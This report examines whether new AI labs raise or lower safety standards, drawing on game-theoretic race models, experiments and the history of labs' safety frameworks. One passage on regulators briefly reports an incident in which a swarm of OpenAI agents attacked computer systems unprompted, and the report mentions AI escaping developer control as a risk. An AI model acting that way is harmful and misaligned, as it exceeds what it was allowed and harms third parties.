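# Do New AI Labs Raise or Lower Safety Standards Across the Industry?

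## How a new firm can change an industry's safety standards

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were early frontier labs. Anthropic entered in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and several younger companies have followed, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Each new lab competes with existing labs for customers and staff, which may lead the existing labs to change practices that affect safety, such as how long they test a model before release or how hard they make it to misuse. People who build and study AI disagree about whether these changes raise or lower safety standards.

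The best-known advocate of entry is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Amodei calls this a race to the top, meaning competition in which firms copy or outdo each other's safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) explains how it works. A careful company publishes its safety techniques, and rivals can adopt them. Recruits who chose the company for some responsible practice tell the employers they turned down, and those employers become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Amodei's test is that the company's existence has to leave the total risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be.

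Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until August 2026, is more pessimistic about competition. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Benton says safety researchers inside the labs feel stuck, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may contribute to enormous harm if they carry on. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who chaired the International AI Safety Report, rejects the labs' reasoning for continuing. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) says each American company believes it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally. Once several companies believe this, newcomers have a reason to enter and nobody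 has a reason to slow down. The feared result is a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because it sees rivals doing so or expects them to.

Amodei acknowledges that danger and calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". The dispute is about whether the pressure to lower standards is stronger than the pressure to raise them, and critics doubt that a company in the race is the right judge of that. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it warns about. Evidence could settle some of this, but only once higher and lower standards are defined.

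### The average, the best firm and the worst firm

In this report, a safety standard is the level of care firms take in practice, whatever they promise in their policies. An industry's standard can be measured by its average, best or worst firm, and a new firm can move these measures in different directions. Suppose an industry has three existing firms, A, B and C, which score 8, 6 and 4 out of 10 for care.

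| Situation | A | B | C | Entrant | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry | 8 | 6 | 4 | – | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Careless entrant, no reaction | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5.25 | 8 | 3 |
| Careless entrant, incumbents tighten | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6.5 | 9 | 3 |
| Careful entrant, no reaction | 8 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6.75 | 9 | 4 |
| Careful entrant, C cuts testing to keep up | 8 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 6.25 | 9 | 2 |

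When the incumbents tighten their standards, the industry average rises even though the newcomer is the least careful firm. The incumbents may have found that customers would pay to avoid the newcomer's mistakes. When a very careful newcomer enters and C cuts its testing, the average rises but the worst score falls sharply. Whether entry seems to raise or lower standards can therefore depend on whether we measure the average or the worst firm.

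A before-and-after comparison also combines two effects. Adding a firm with 3 points lowers the average from 6 to 5.25 even if no incumbent changes anything. This is the composition effect, which comes only from counting the entrant's own record. The response effect is the change in incumbents' practice that the entrant causes, such as an improvement that raises the average from 5.25 to 6.5. The response effect is hard to establish because incumbents also change their practice after an accident, a new law or a technical advance, and nobody can observe what they would have done had the entrant stayed away.

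For everyday harms, the average is the better guide, preferably weighted by each firm's share of use. A chatbot's bad medical advice hurts the people who rely on it, so the total harm depends on how many people use each product. If the 3-point entrant wins a tenth of the market and the incumbents split the rest equally, the weighted average falls only to 5.7.

If an AI system escaped its developer's control or helped someone start a pandemic, people who had never used it would suffer too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds this shared harm into a formal model in which a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. The riskiest lab therefore has a large effect on everyone's risk. Suppose three labs each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 3 percent. A fourth lab with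 a 10 percent chance raises that to nearly 13 percent, and if the other three respond by halving their own risk, the total falls only to about 11 percent.

The same arithmetic shows how even a careful new lab can raise the total risk. A fourth lab that runs the same 1 percent risk as the others takes the total from 3 percent to almost 4. To pass Amodei's test, it has to induce the other three to cut their risk by about a third, and that only brings the total back to about 3 percent. The comparison is more favorable if the newcomer displaces a less careful lab that would otherwise have had its staff and customers, so much of the argument depends on who would have taken its place.

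### Slower effects, through regulators and through time

New firms can also change what regulators think is feasible. Once one firm adopts an expensive safety measure, its rivals find it harder to tell a legislature that nobody can. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access much like an employee's. Later that month six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which by Amodei's account called for similar steps across the industry. This sequence is only weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced officials. Amodei's proposal was partly a reaction to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and that incident could have moved officials without Anthropic's example. Gan also notes that the accord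 sets no penalties.

Regulators also have reason to be wary of what incumbents ask for. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American labs are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. A strict rule that incumbents request may protect the public, shut out a cheap competitor, or do both, and regulators have to work out which.

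A new firm can also lower safety by leaving less time for safety research, which can take years to pay off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a compressed timeline leaves less room for this work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which warned of a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Amodei concedes part of the point, saying that a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In Gan's model, more labs make each lab race harder. In its illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months under a common rule. This effect may not show up in any of the three measures of a standard. A lab may test as carefully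 as it did the year before and still be less safe, because its models have advanced beyond what anyone knows how to control.

### Harms that customers notice and harms to outsiders

Competition rewards careful firms most reliably when buyers can see the difference in their products. If a coding assistant keeps inserting bugs, its users lose time and can switch to another. A new firm with a more dependable product therefore puts pressure on its competitors to become more dependable, even without regulation.

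Other harms fall on people who never bought the product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that generates intimate images of someone without consent. They class this as a market failure because the company's development spending doesn't account for all the harm to society. Misuse for cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system also harm third parties, on a larger scale. Companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Lawsuits could in principle make companies pay for these harms, but a victim may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, whoever deployed it and the user.

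A lab that delays a release for more testing, meanwhile, may immediately lose customers to one that does not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that when one company reduces its testing to release sooner, the others come under pressure to match it, and all of them end up spending less on safety than they would have liked, in roughly the same relative positions as before. People behaved somewhat similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. So a new rival could make the same company more careful about errors and less careful about misuse.

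The two kinds of harm are harder to separate than this suggests, because customers can miss harms to themselves. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Users who enjoy the warmth may well choose the less reliable model.

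Customers also sometimes care about how a product affects other people. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and in the following days its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But the episode also supports the pessimists, because the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models, and within hours OpenAI, which says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, had announced a deal to supply classified networks. A few days of downloads are weak evidence of lasting demand for restraint, but the way labs now sell their products is somewhat better evidence. Last Week in AI (2026), a newsletter, named price and safety routing, which passes risky requests to a weaker model, as main selling points of the models that Anthropic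 and OpenAI released that September. Much of the benefit of safety routing goes to people other than the buyer.

### Safety frameworks and open-weight models

Frontier labs set out most of what they do about harms to outsiders in safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. The core of a framework is usually a set of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the lab will tighten its security, restrict deployment and monitor use. Some frameworks commit the lab to stronger measures at the highest risk levels. Meta's policy is to withhold a model that reaches its "high" risk level and to stop development at "critical".

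Several labs have published safety frameworks since 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to do so, and in 2025 a dozen companies published or updated one. This looks like a race to the top, at least on paper, but it is much less clear whether labs have become more careful. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness of the safety measures that leading developers have voluntarily adopted. Nobody carries out standardised external audits of compliance, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. Unlike safety rules in aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks typically don't put a number on acceptable risk. There is some sign that they affect decisions, though it comes from the developers themselves. In 2025 several developers reported that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed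 one of their thresholds, and that they had applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Legislators have begun to turn parts of this practice into a legal minimum for every firm their laws cover. The EU's AI Act imposes safety obligations on developers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in 2025 guides compliance. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Both sets of requirements were too new in early 2026 for Bengio and colleagues to judge their effect.

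Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. They let independent researchers study capable systems that would otherwise stay on a company's servers. They also leave the developer with little control, because the download does not include the filters and monitoring on those servers, and users can undo some of the safety training with simple modifications. A lab cannot recall a model once it is released, so one careless release may permanently lower the worst-firm measure. It can also affect other labs' decisions, because some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models already make possible. The more dangerous the models already in circulation, the smaller that addition looks.

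To judge how a new firm affected safety in its industry, whether it was an AI lab, an airline, a drug maker or a cryptocurrency exchange, we need to answer three questions. How safe was the firm compared with the incumbents of its day? How did the incumbents respond, and would they have done the same without it? What minimum did the law impose on every firm? Without an answer to the last question, it is easy to credit competition with precautions that the law required.

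## What economic models and experiments predict when another firm joins the race

Economists and game theorists have used formal models of how AI labs respond to each other to make predictions about the response effect. Each model specifies the outcomes each lab wants and the actions it can choose. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no lab could do better by changing its own choice alone. In most of the models here, an extra lab makes the others less careful. In a few, it makes them more careful, and the results differ because of a handful of assumptions.

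### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the simplest models, in which several labs race to build the first very powerful AI. Each lab has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is c − s, and the lab with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' AIs never run, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

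A lab's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much each lab minds losing to another. At an enmity of 0 a lab doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that these payoffs make a disaster equally bad for every lab, so a lab cannot protect itself by staying out of the lead.

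Suppose all the labs know each other's capabilities, and the most capable lab leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff from doing so is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

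The leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't give the runner-up a reason to try to overtake it. That level is Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

Another lab raises the danger because it tends to shrink the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, then n labs divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size. The average lead is therefore 1/(n + 1), and at an enmity of 1 this is also the leader's expected safety. That safety level is 33 percent with two labs, 25 percent with three and 17 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula gives the same results, with the chance of disaster rising from 67 percent with two labs to 83 percent with five. The effect shrinks with each new lab. The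 third lowers expected safety by 8 percentage points, and the sixth lowers it by about 2.

Real entrants are not random draws, however, and their effect depends on how their capability compares with that of the existing firms. In this model the most dangerous entrant is one that arrives close to the leader, whether slightly behind or slightly ahead. If the leader has a capability of 0.5 and the runner-up 0.3, the leader's safety at an enmity of 1 is 20 percent. A newcomer at 0.2 does not change that, but one at 0.45 cuts the leader's safety to 5 percent. A newcomer at 0.9 becomes the leader, and its large lead lets it maintain 40 percent safety.

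The result also depends on what the labs know. If each lab knows only its own capability, expected safety in this example is still 1/(n + 1). If no lab knows even its own, expected safety rises to 1/n, which is 50 percent with two labs and 20 percent with five. In this last case, a small cut in safety improves a lab's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the lab suffers from the cut only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so with more rivals it expects less harm from the cut and has more reason to make it.

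Extra labs make the race safer in one situation, when each lab knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak labs then cut their precautions, and the more labs there are, the less likely the winner is to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the formula gives a 3 percent chance of disaster with two labs and 1.3 percent with five.

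Enmity can matter as much as the number of labs. In the original example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1 and are known to everyone, halving the enmity among five labs lowers the chance of disaster from 83 percent to 67 percent, the same as for two labs at full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between groups as well as encouraging them to merge.

### The same resources split among more labs

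*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. In the model, dividing the industry's resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

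An article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, attributes this to a collective-action problem, since no firm can easily slow down alone. The incentive to cut safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model probably applies here too, since a firm gains less from its own precautions when another firm is likely to finish first.

The comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed, whereas a new lab usually brings in some new money. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at a critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, giving firms more resources may improve safety when there are few of them, because they can pursue safety and capability together. This suggests that the same investment could help in a market of two or three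 labs and do harm in a crowded one.

Below the critical size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway, because a firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and try to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. It also means a lab can have a selfish reason to support industry-wide rules, since a common limit relieves the pressure to match rivals.

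### How much one careful lab can achieve

In this model, if one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, because that firm has become less likely to beat them. Unlike Amodei's race to the top, this doesn't require the rivals to admire the careful firm or copy anything from it.

UChicago Harris describes how a government-sponsored developer that puts safety ahead of speed can encourage private competitors to act more cautiously, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that such entry can improve welfare in some environments. The commitment to caution also has to be believable. A private lab that promises to hold back will be tempted to break its promise just when it has a chance of winning, and rivals who foresee this have little reason to slow down.

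Gan is less optimistic about how much a lone firm can do. In Gan's model of shared catastrophe, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research. In one scenario, three racing labs make as much progress in 18 months as they would in 69 months under a common rule. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if they race and 4.1 percent under the rule. If one lab adopts the slower pace by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. In both models, rivals can respond to restraint by slowing down, but in Gan's the response is too weak to replace a rule that binds everyone.

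Putting more computing power into safety is also a poor substitute for slowing down in this scenario. Even if every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of the assumed 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. For the same reason, Gan concludes that the White House accord, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, would not slow the race.

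Adding labs makes each one race harder because of what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab gets the full benefit of a better chance at the prize, but it counts only its share of the danger that its speed creates. With three equal labs, each counts a third of that danger, and with five, a fifth. This assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

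If every lab immediately published its capability findings as open source, labs in the model would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would bear all the danger its research added. Gan warns that real open-source releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

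All of Gan's figures depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the intensity of the contest so that labs would choose that share. No intensity produces that choice if the race takes less than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent. The direction of the results is therefore more informative than their size.

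### When extra rivals reduce recklessness

Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists behind the AGI paper, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier about the effect of the number of players. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends entirely on the most reckless player.

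In this model, the most reckless player sets the risk, so a more cautious player doesn't reduce it and only becomes less likely to win. The cautious player therefore loosens its restrictions until it matches the most reckless one. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, even if they differ greatly in how much they want to win. Their shared level of recklessness depends only on the player who most wants to win.

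In this model, adding players beyond two makes the best equilibrium safer. If nobody causes a catastrophe, a player who chooses looseness x wins the prize with a probability of x^α divided by the sum of x^α across all players, where α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. When all N players are equally loose, loosening slightly raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The gain shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a bigger field. A player's main loss from a catastrophe, its own destruction, does not shrink as players are added.

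Suppose each player would accept a 1-point higher chance of catastrophe in return for a 10-point higher chance of winning. If α is 3 and the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen, Polborn's formula gives a chance of catastrophe of about 7 percent with two players, 6 percent with three and under 5 percent with five. A sole developer would have no rival to beat and so no reason to take the risk. If α is 30, the chance of catastrophe with two players is about 42 percent.

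The result holds for additional players who are no more reckless than the existing ones. If the third player would instead accept a 3-point increase in the chance of catastrophe for the same 10 points, then with α at 3 the risk rises from 7 percent to about 15 percent, because the two original players loosen their restrictions to match the newcomer. A reckless entrant could therefore make the industry more dangerous, even though adding a competitor would otherwise make it safer.

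Polborn also assumes that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe, which seems reasonable when the catastrophe is extinction. A more serious limitation is that the result describes only the least reckless equilibrium. It is always also an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, and this is the only equilibrium when a technological advantage is decisive enough.

The prediction differs from those of the other models partly because of what a lab loses in a catastrophe. In Gan's model it loses a commercial stake, which is smaller when more labs compete for the same prize, while in Polborn's it mainly loses its existence. A lab's founder may care most about the lab's existence while its investors care most about their commercial stake, so the effect of another entrant could depend on who controls the company.

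The models also differ in whose carelessness matters. Armstrong and colleagues let only the winner's AI run, which makes sense if the first very powerful system determines everything that follows. Polborn's assumption fits today's situation better, because many labs have models in use at the same time and any of them could cause harm.

### Everyday errors and who pays for them

Competition looks better for safety when firms bear the harm from their own mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one company that provides a language model and several firms that use it in their products, such as travel agencies that answer customers with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agencies and the provider can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training.

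Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, which lets it take business from its competitors. Much of the profit it gains this way is profit its competitors lose, so the industry as a whole gains less than the agency does. The more alike the agencies' products are, the more a change in one agency's costs affects the others.

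The model provider, which more closely resembles a frontier lab, may spend too little on safety. It earns money from safety only through the fees it negotiates, and the agencies keep part of the benefit. A legal minimum raises safety investment in the model, although a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

These findings support competition only in a narrow range of cases. Tsoy covers errors that become rarer with more training data, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. The benchmark is the level that would maximize the firms' combined profits, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when another firm enters. Since the main model has a single provider, it provides little evidence about rivalry between labs.

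Jagadeesan and colleagues (2025) model market entry. As Tsoy describes it, a provider can enter only if its AI model is sufficiently safe compared with others. The level of safety required may depend on who is entering. Unlike an established company, a newcomer has few existing customers to lose over a scandal. If customers and the press therefore hold the newcomer to a lower standard, it can enter with a less safe model than an incumbent would risk releasing.

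### Whether rivals can see and trust each other

Labs might also slow down together without a rule, if each expects the others to do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield warned in 2019 that strategic competition may undermine cooperation on responsible AI development, but they didn't build a formal model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, formally model two firms. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good, and the further the leader goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop, provided the other does too.

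If the firms can see each other's actions perfectly, they manage to stop. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will notice and, no longer under threat, will prefer to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. An additional lab would therefore not by itself prevent a halt, as long as everyone could see what it was doing and knew it was rational.

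If news of a stop travels slowly, the cooperation can fail. The firm that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival responds, and when the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust matters as well. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop, and they find three outcomes:

- When trust is low, the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
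- When trust is intermediate, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when news travels even faster.

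*Racing to Ruin* models two firms and doesn't include a later entrant, so its implications for a new lab are inferences. Incumbents who have watched each other for years may have some idea of who would stop. A new lab has no such record, and if incumbents suspect it would never stop, their trust could fall below the level at which stopping is possible. By the same reasoning, a newcomer that opened itself to outside inspection early would damage trust less.

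In a companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms slow down and speed up again instead of stopping for good. They assume that safety knowledge improves at a steady rate and that disaster becomes possible only when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. They mainly study equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. In these equilibria, firms race when the risk is low, may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge when it is intermediate, and keep pace when it is high. Faster progress in safety research also favors keeping pace. So self-interested firms are most likely to restrain themselves when they know the danger is great.

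Hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain. If rivals learn about a lab's internal models only when it deploys them, the lab can build a larger lead before they react, which makes cheating more attractive. This may be a particular problem with new labs, since rivals have no public model to judge them by until their first release.

### Early deployment, which economists also call entry

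Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, warn of both a race to the bottom and "insufficient entry", but they use "entry" differently from the rest of this report. Their model always has two firms. A firm enters by deploying an AI system in the first of two periods, before anyone knows whether it is safe, instead of testing it privately and waiting. Insufficient entry therefore means that firms deploy too late, not that too few companies are founded.

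In this model, firms race to the bottom because deploying early wins a larger share of the market. Both may deploy early even when their combined profits would be higher if they waited. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because both are then more likely to turn out safe, and deploying early helps a firm most when its rival's technology is also safe. Fear of missing out can also lead both firms to deploy early, each only because it expects the other to.

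Similar technologies can also cause excessive delay. If one firm's release would reveal whether the other's product is safe, each has a reason to let the other go first. Choi and colleagues find that this happens when private testing is relatively uninformative. They measure both outcomes against what would maximize the two firms' joint profits, so a delay that is excessive by this standard may still be good for the public.

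According to Choi and colleagues, when there is a large reward for being first, premature deployment is more likely if labs share the same faults. This applies indirectly to a new company, which is likely to share its rivals' faults if it uses much the same methods.

### People and language models in a simulated race

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people online and paired them, with each person playing a technology company. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won a prize worth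 £2.

Players who chose Unsafe risked losing their earnings from the race only if they won it. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that chance.

The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, participants chose it 64 percent of the time. The researchers also expected a separate test of each person's willingness to gamble to predict who would play Unsafe, but it did not.

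The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, and the evidence for it is weak. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what participants did in the first round. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the relationship disappears or even reverses slightly, with players who were ahead a little more likely to choose Unsafe again.

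There is better evidence that people respond to what their rival does. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it, depending on the version of the analysis. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. Some of this effect may reflect differences between pairs, since two players who both like to take risks will seem to be copying each other. In an analysis that allows for such differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

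Carelessness that spreads between rivals would matter a great deal once a careless lab joined the race. But the experiment always had two players, so it cannot show what happens when a third joins. In most of the models above, a disaster harms everyone, but in the experiment the risk fell only on the person who took it, so participants had no reason to worry about provoking an opponent into causing a catastrophe.

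*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to as many as five players, using language models in place of people. Unsafe play didn't consistently rise or fall as the number of players increased from three to five, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but struggled to keep track of the race or calculate their expected payoffs. Pham and colleagues therefore treat their results as exploratory, and the results are not much of a guide to how companies would behave.

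### Which assumptions lead to which result

The table lists the assumption behind each main result. Some results are about adding a firm, and others are about more intense competition between existing firms.

| Assumption | Effect on safety | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labs know each other's capabilities, and only the winner's precautions matter | Falls on average with each extra lab | Armstrong and colleagues |
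| Labs know only their own capability, which matters much more than risk-taking | Rises with extra labs | Armstrong and colleagues |
| More firms share a fixed pool of resources | Falls | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
| One firm makes a believable commitment to caution | Rises, because rivals slow down | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
| Each lab counts only its share of the danger it adds | Falls with extra labs, and one lab's restraint only partly helps | Gan |
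| Every lab publishes its capability findings at once | Rises to the level of a common rule | Gan |
| The most reckless player sets the risk, and everyone fears destruction more than they value winning | Rises with extra players beyond two, but can fall if the newcomer is more reckless | Polborn |
| Firms that use a model pay for its everyday errors | Rises for those errors, with catastrophes left out | Tsoy |
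| Firms doubt that a rival would stop, or find out late that it has | Falls; applying this to a new lab is an inference | Fudenberg and Koh |
| Early deployment wins a larger market share | Falls when firms deploy too soon, though they may also wait to learn from each other | Choi and colleagues |

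## Anthropic, which entered on a promise of safety

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with a group of colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. The founders had helped build OpenAI's largest language models, and they thought they could build the same technology more carefully.

The founders' case for starting a lab, rather than campaigning from outside, rests on their view of where the risk comes from. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so it is not fixed. Amodei also assumes that many companies and countries will be able to build powerful AI. If that is right, a careful lab can reduce the risk from its own models and then try to change how everyone else builds theirs.

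To influence other companies, Anthropic has to compete at the frontier and make money. Companies with strong models would learn little from a safe lab with weak ones, and if the safe lab went bankrupt, they would conclude that caution is unprofitable. If Anthropic succeeds, the race to the top is supposed to spread its practices to rivals. Amodei also expects the public to supervise the industry better once it can read detailed analyses of the risks. He distinguishes this strategy from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI, but critics doubt that a company can follow the strategy without rushing.

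Labs announce most of their safety practices, so anyone can check who adopted each one first, how soon the others followed, and what else was happening at the time.

### Did rivals copy Anthropic's practices?

The best example of Anthropic raising industry standards is its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023 with help from the evaluation group ARC Evals (now METR). The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required stronger safeguards at each level. No other frontier lab had published anything like it, and the others followed over the next year and a half.

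| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 26, 2023 | OpenAI announces a team to prepare for catastrophic risks |
| November 1–2, 2023 | First international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England |
| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
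| May 21–22, 2024 | Seoul summit, where 16 developers promise to publish frameworks |
| February 3, 2025 | Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework |
| February 10–11, 2025 | Paris summit, the deadline for the Seoul promise |

Government summits explain the timing of other labs' safety policies much better than competition for recruits or customers does, even though OpenAI followed Anthropic within three months. The British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI announced its new team less than a week before the summit opened. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Meta published its own a week before the Paris summit deadline.

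Anthropic may still deserve some of the credit. Developers who made the Seoul promise agreed to define danger thresholds and say what they would do on reaching them, much as Anthropic had already done in writing. Governments probably found it easier to ask for such a document once one existed. If so, Anthropic influenced its rivals more through governments than through the market. Frameworks published since 2025 are even weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence, because European and Californian rules now give labs a legal reason to have one.

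Meta's framework came nearly 17 months after Anthropic's. Labs release new models every few months, so a company that takes that long to copy a safety practice can release several models first. The original practice can also change in the meantime. Anthropic narrowed its pledge to pause in early 2026.

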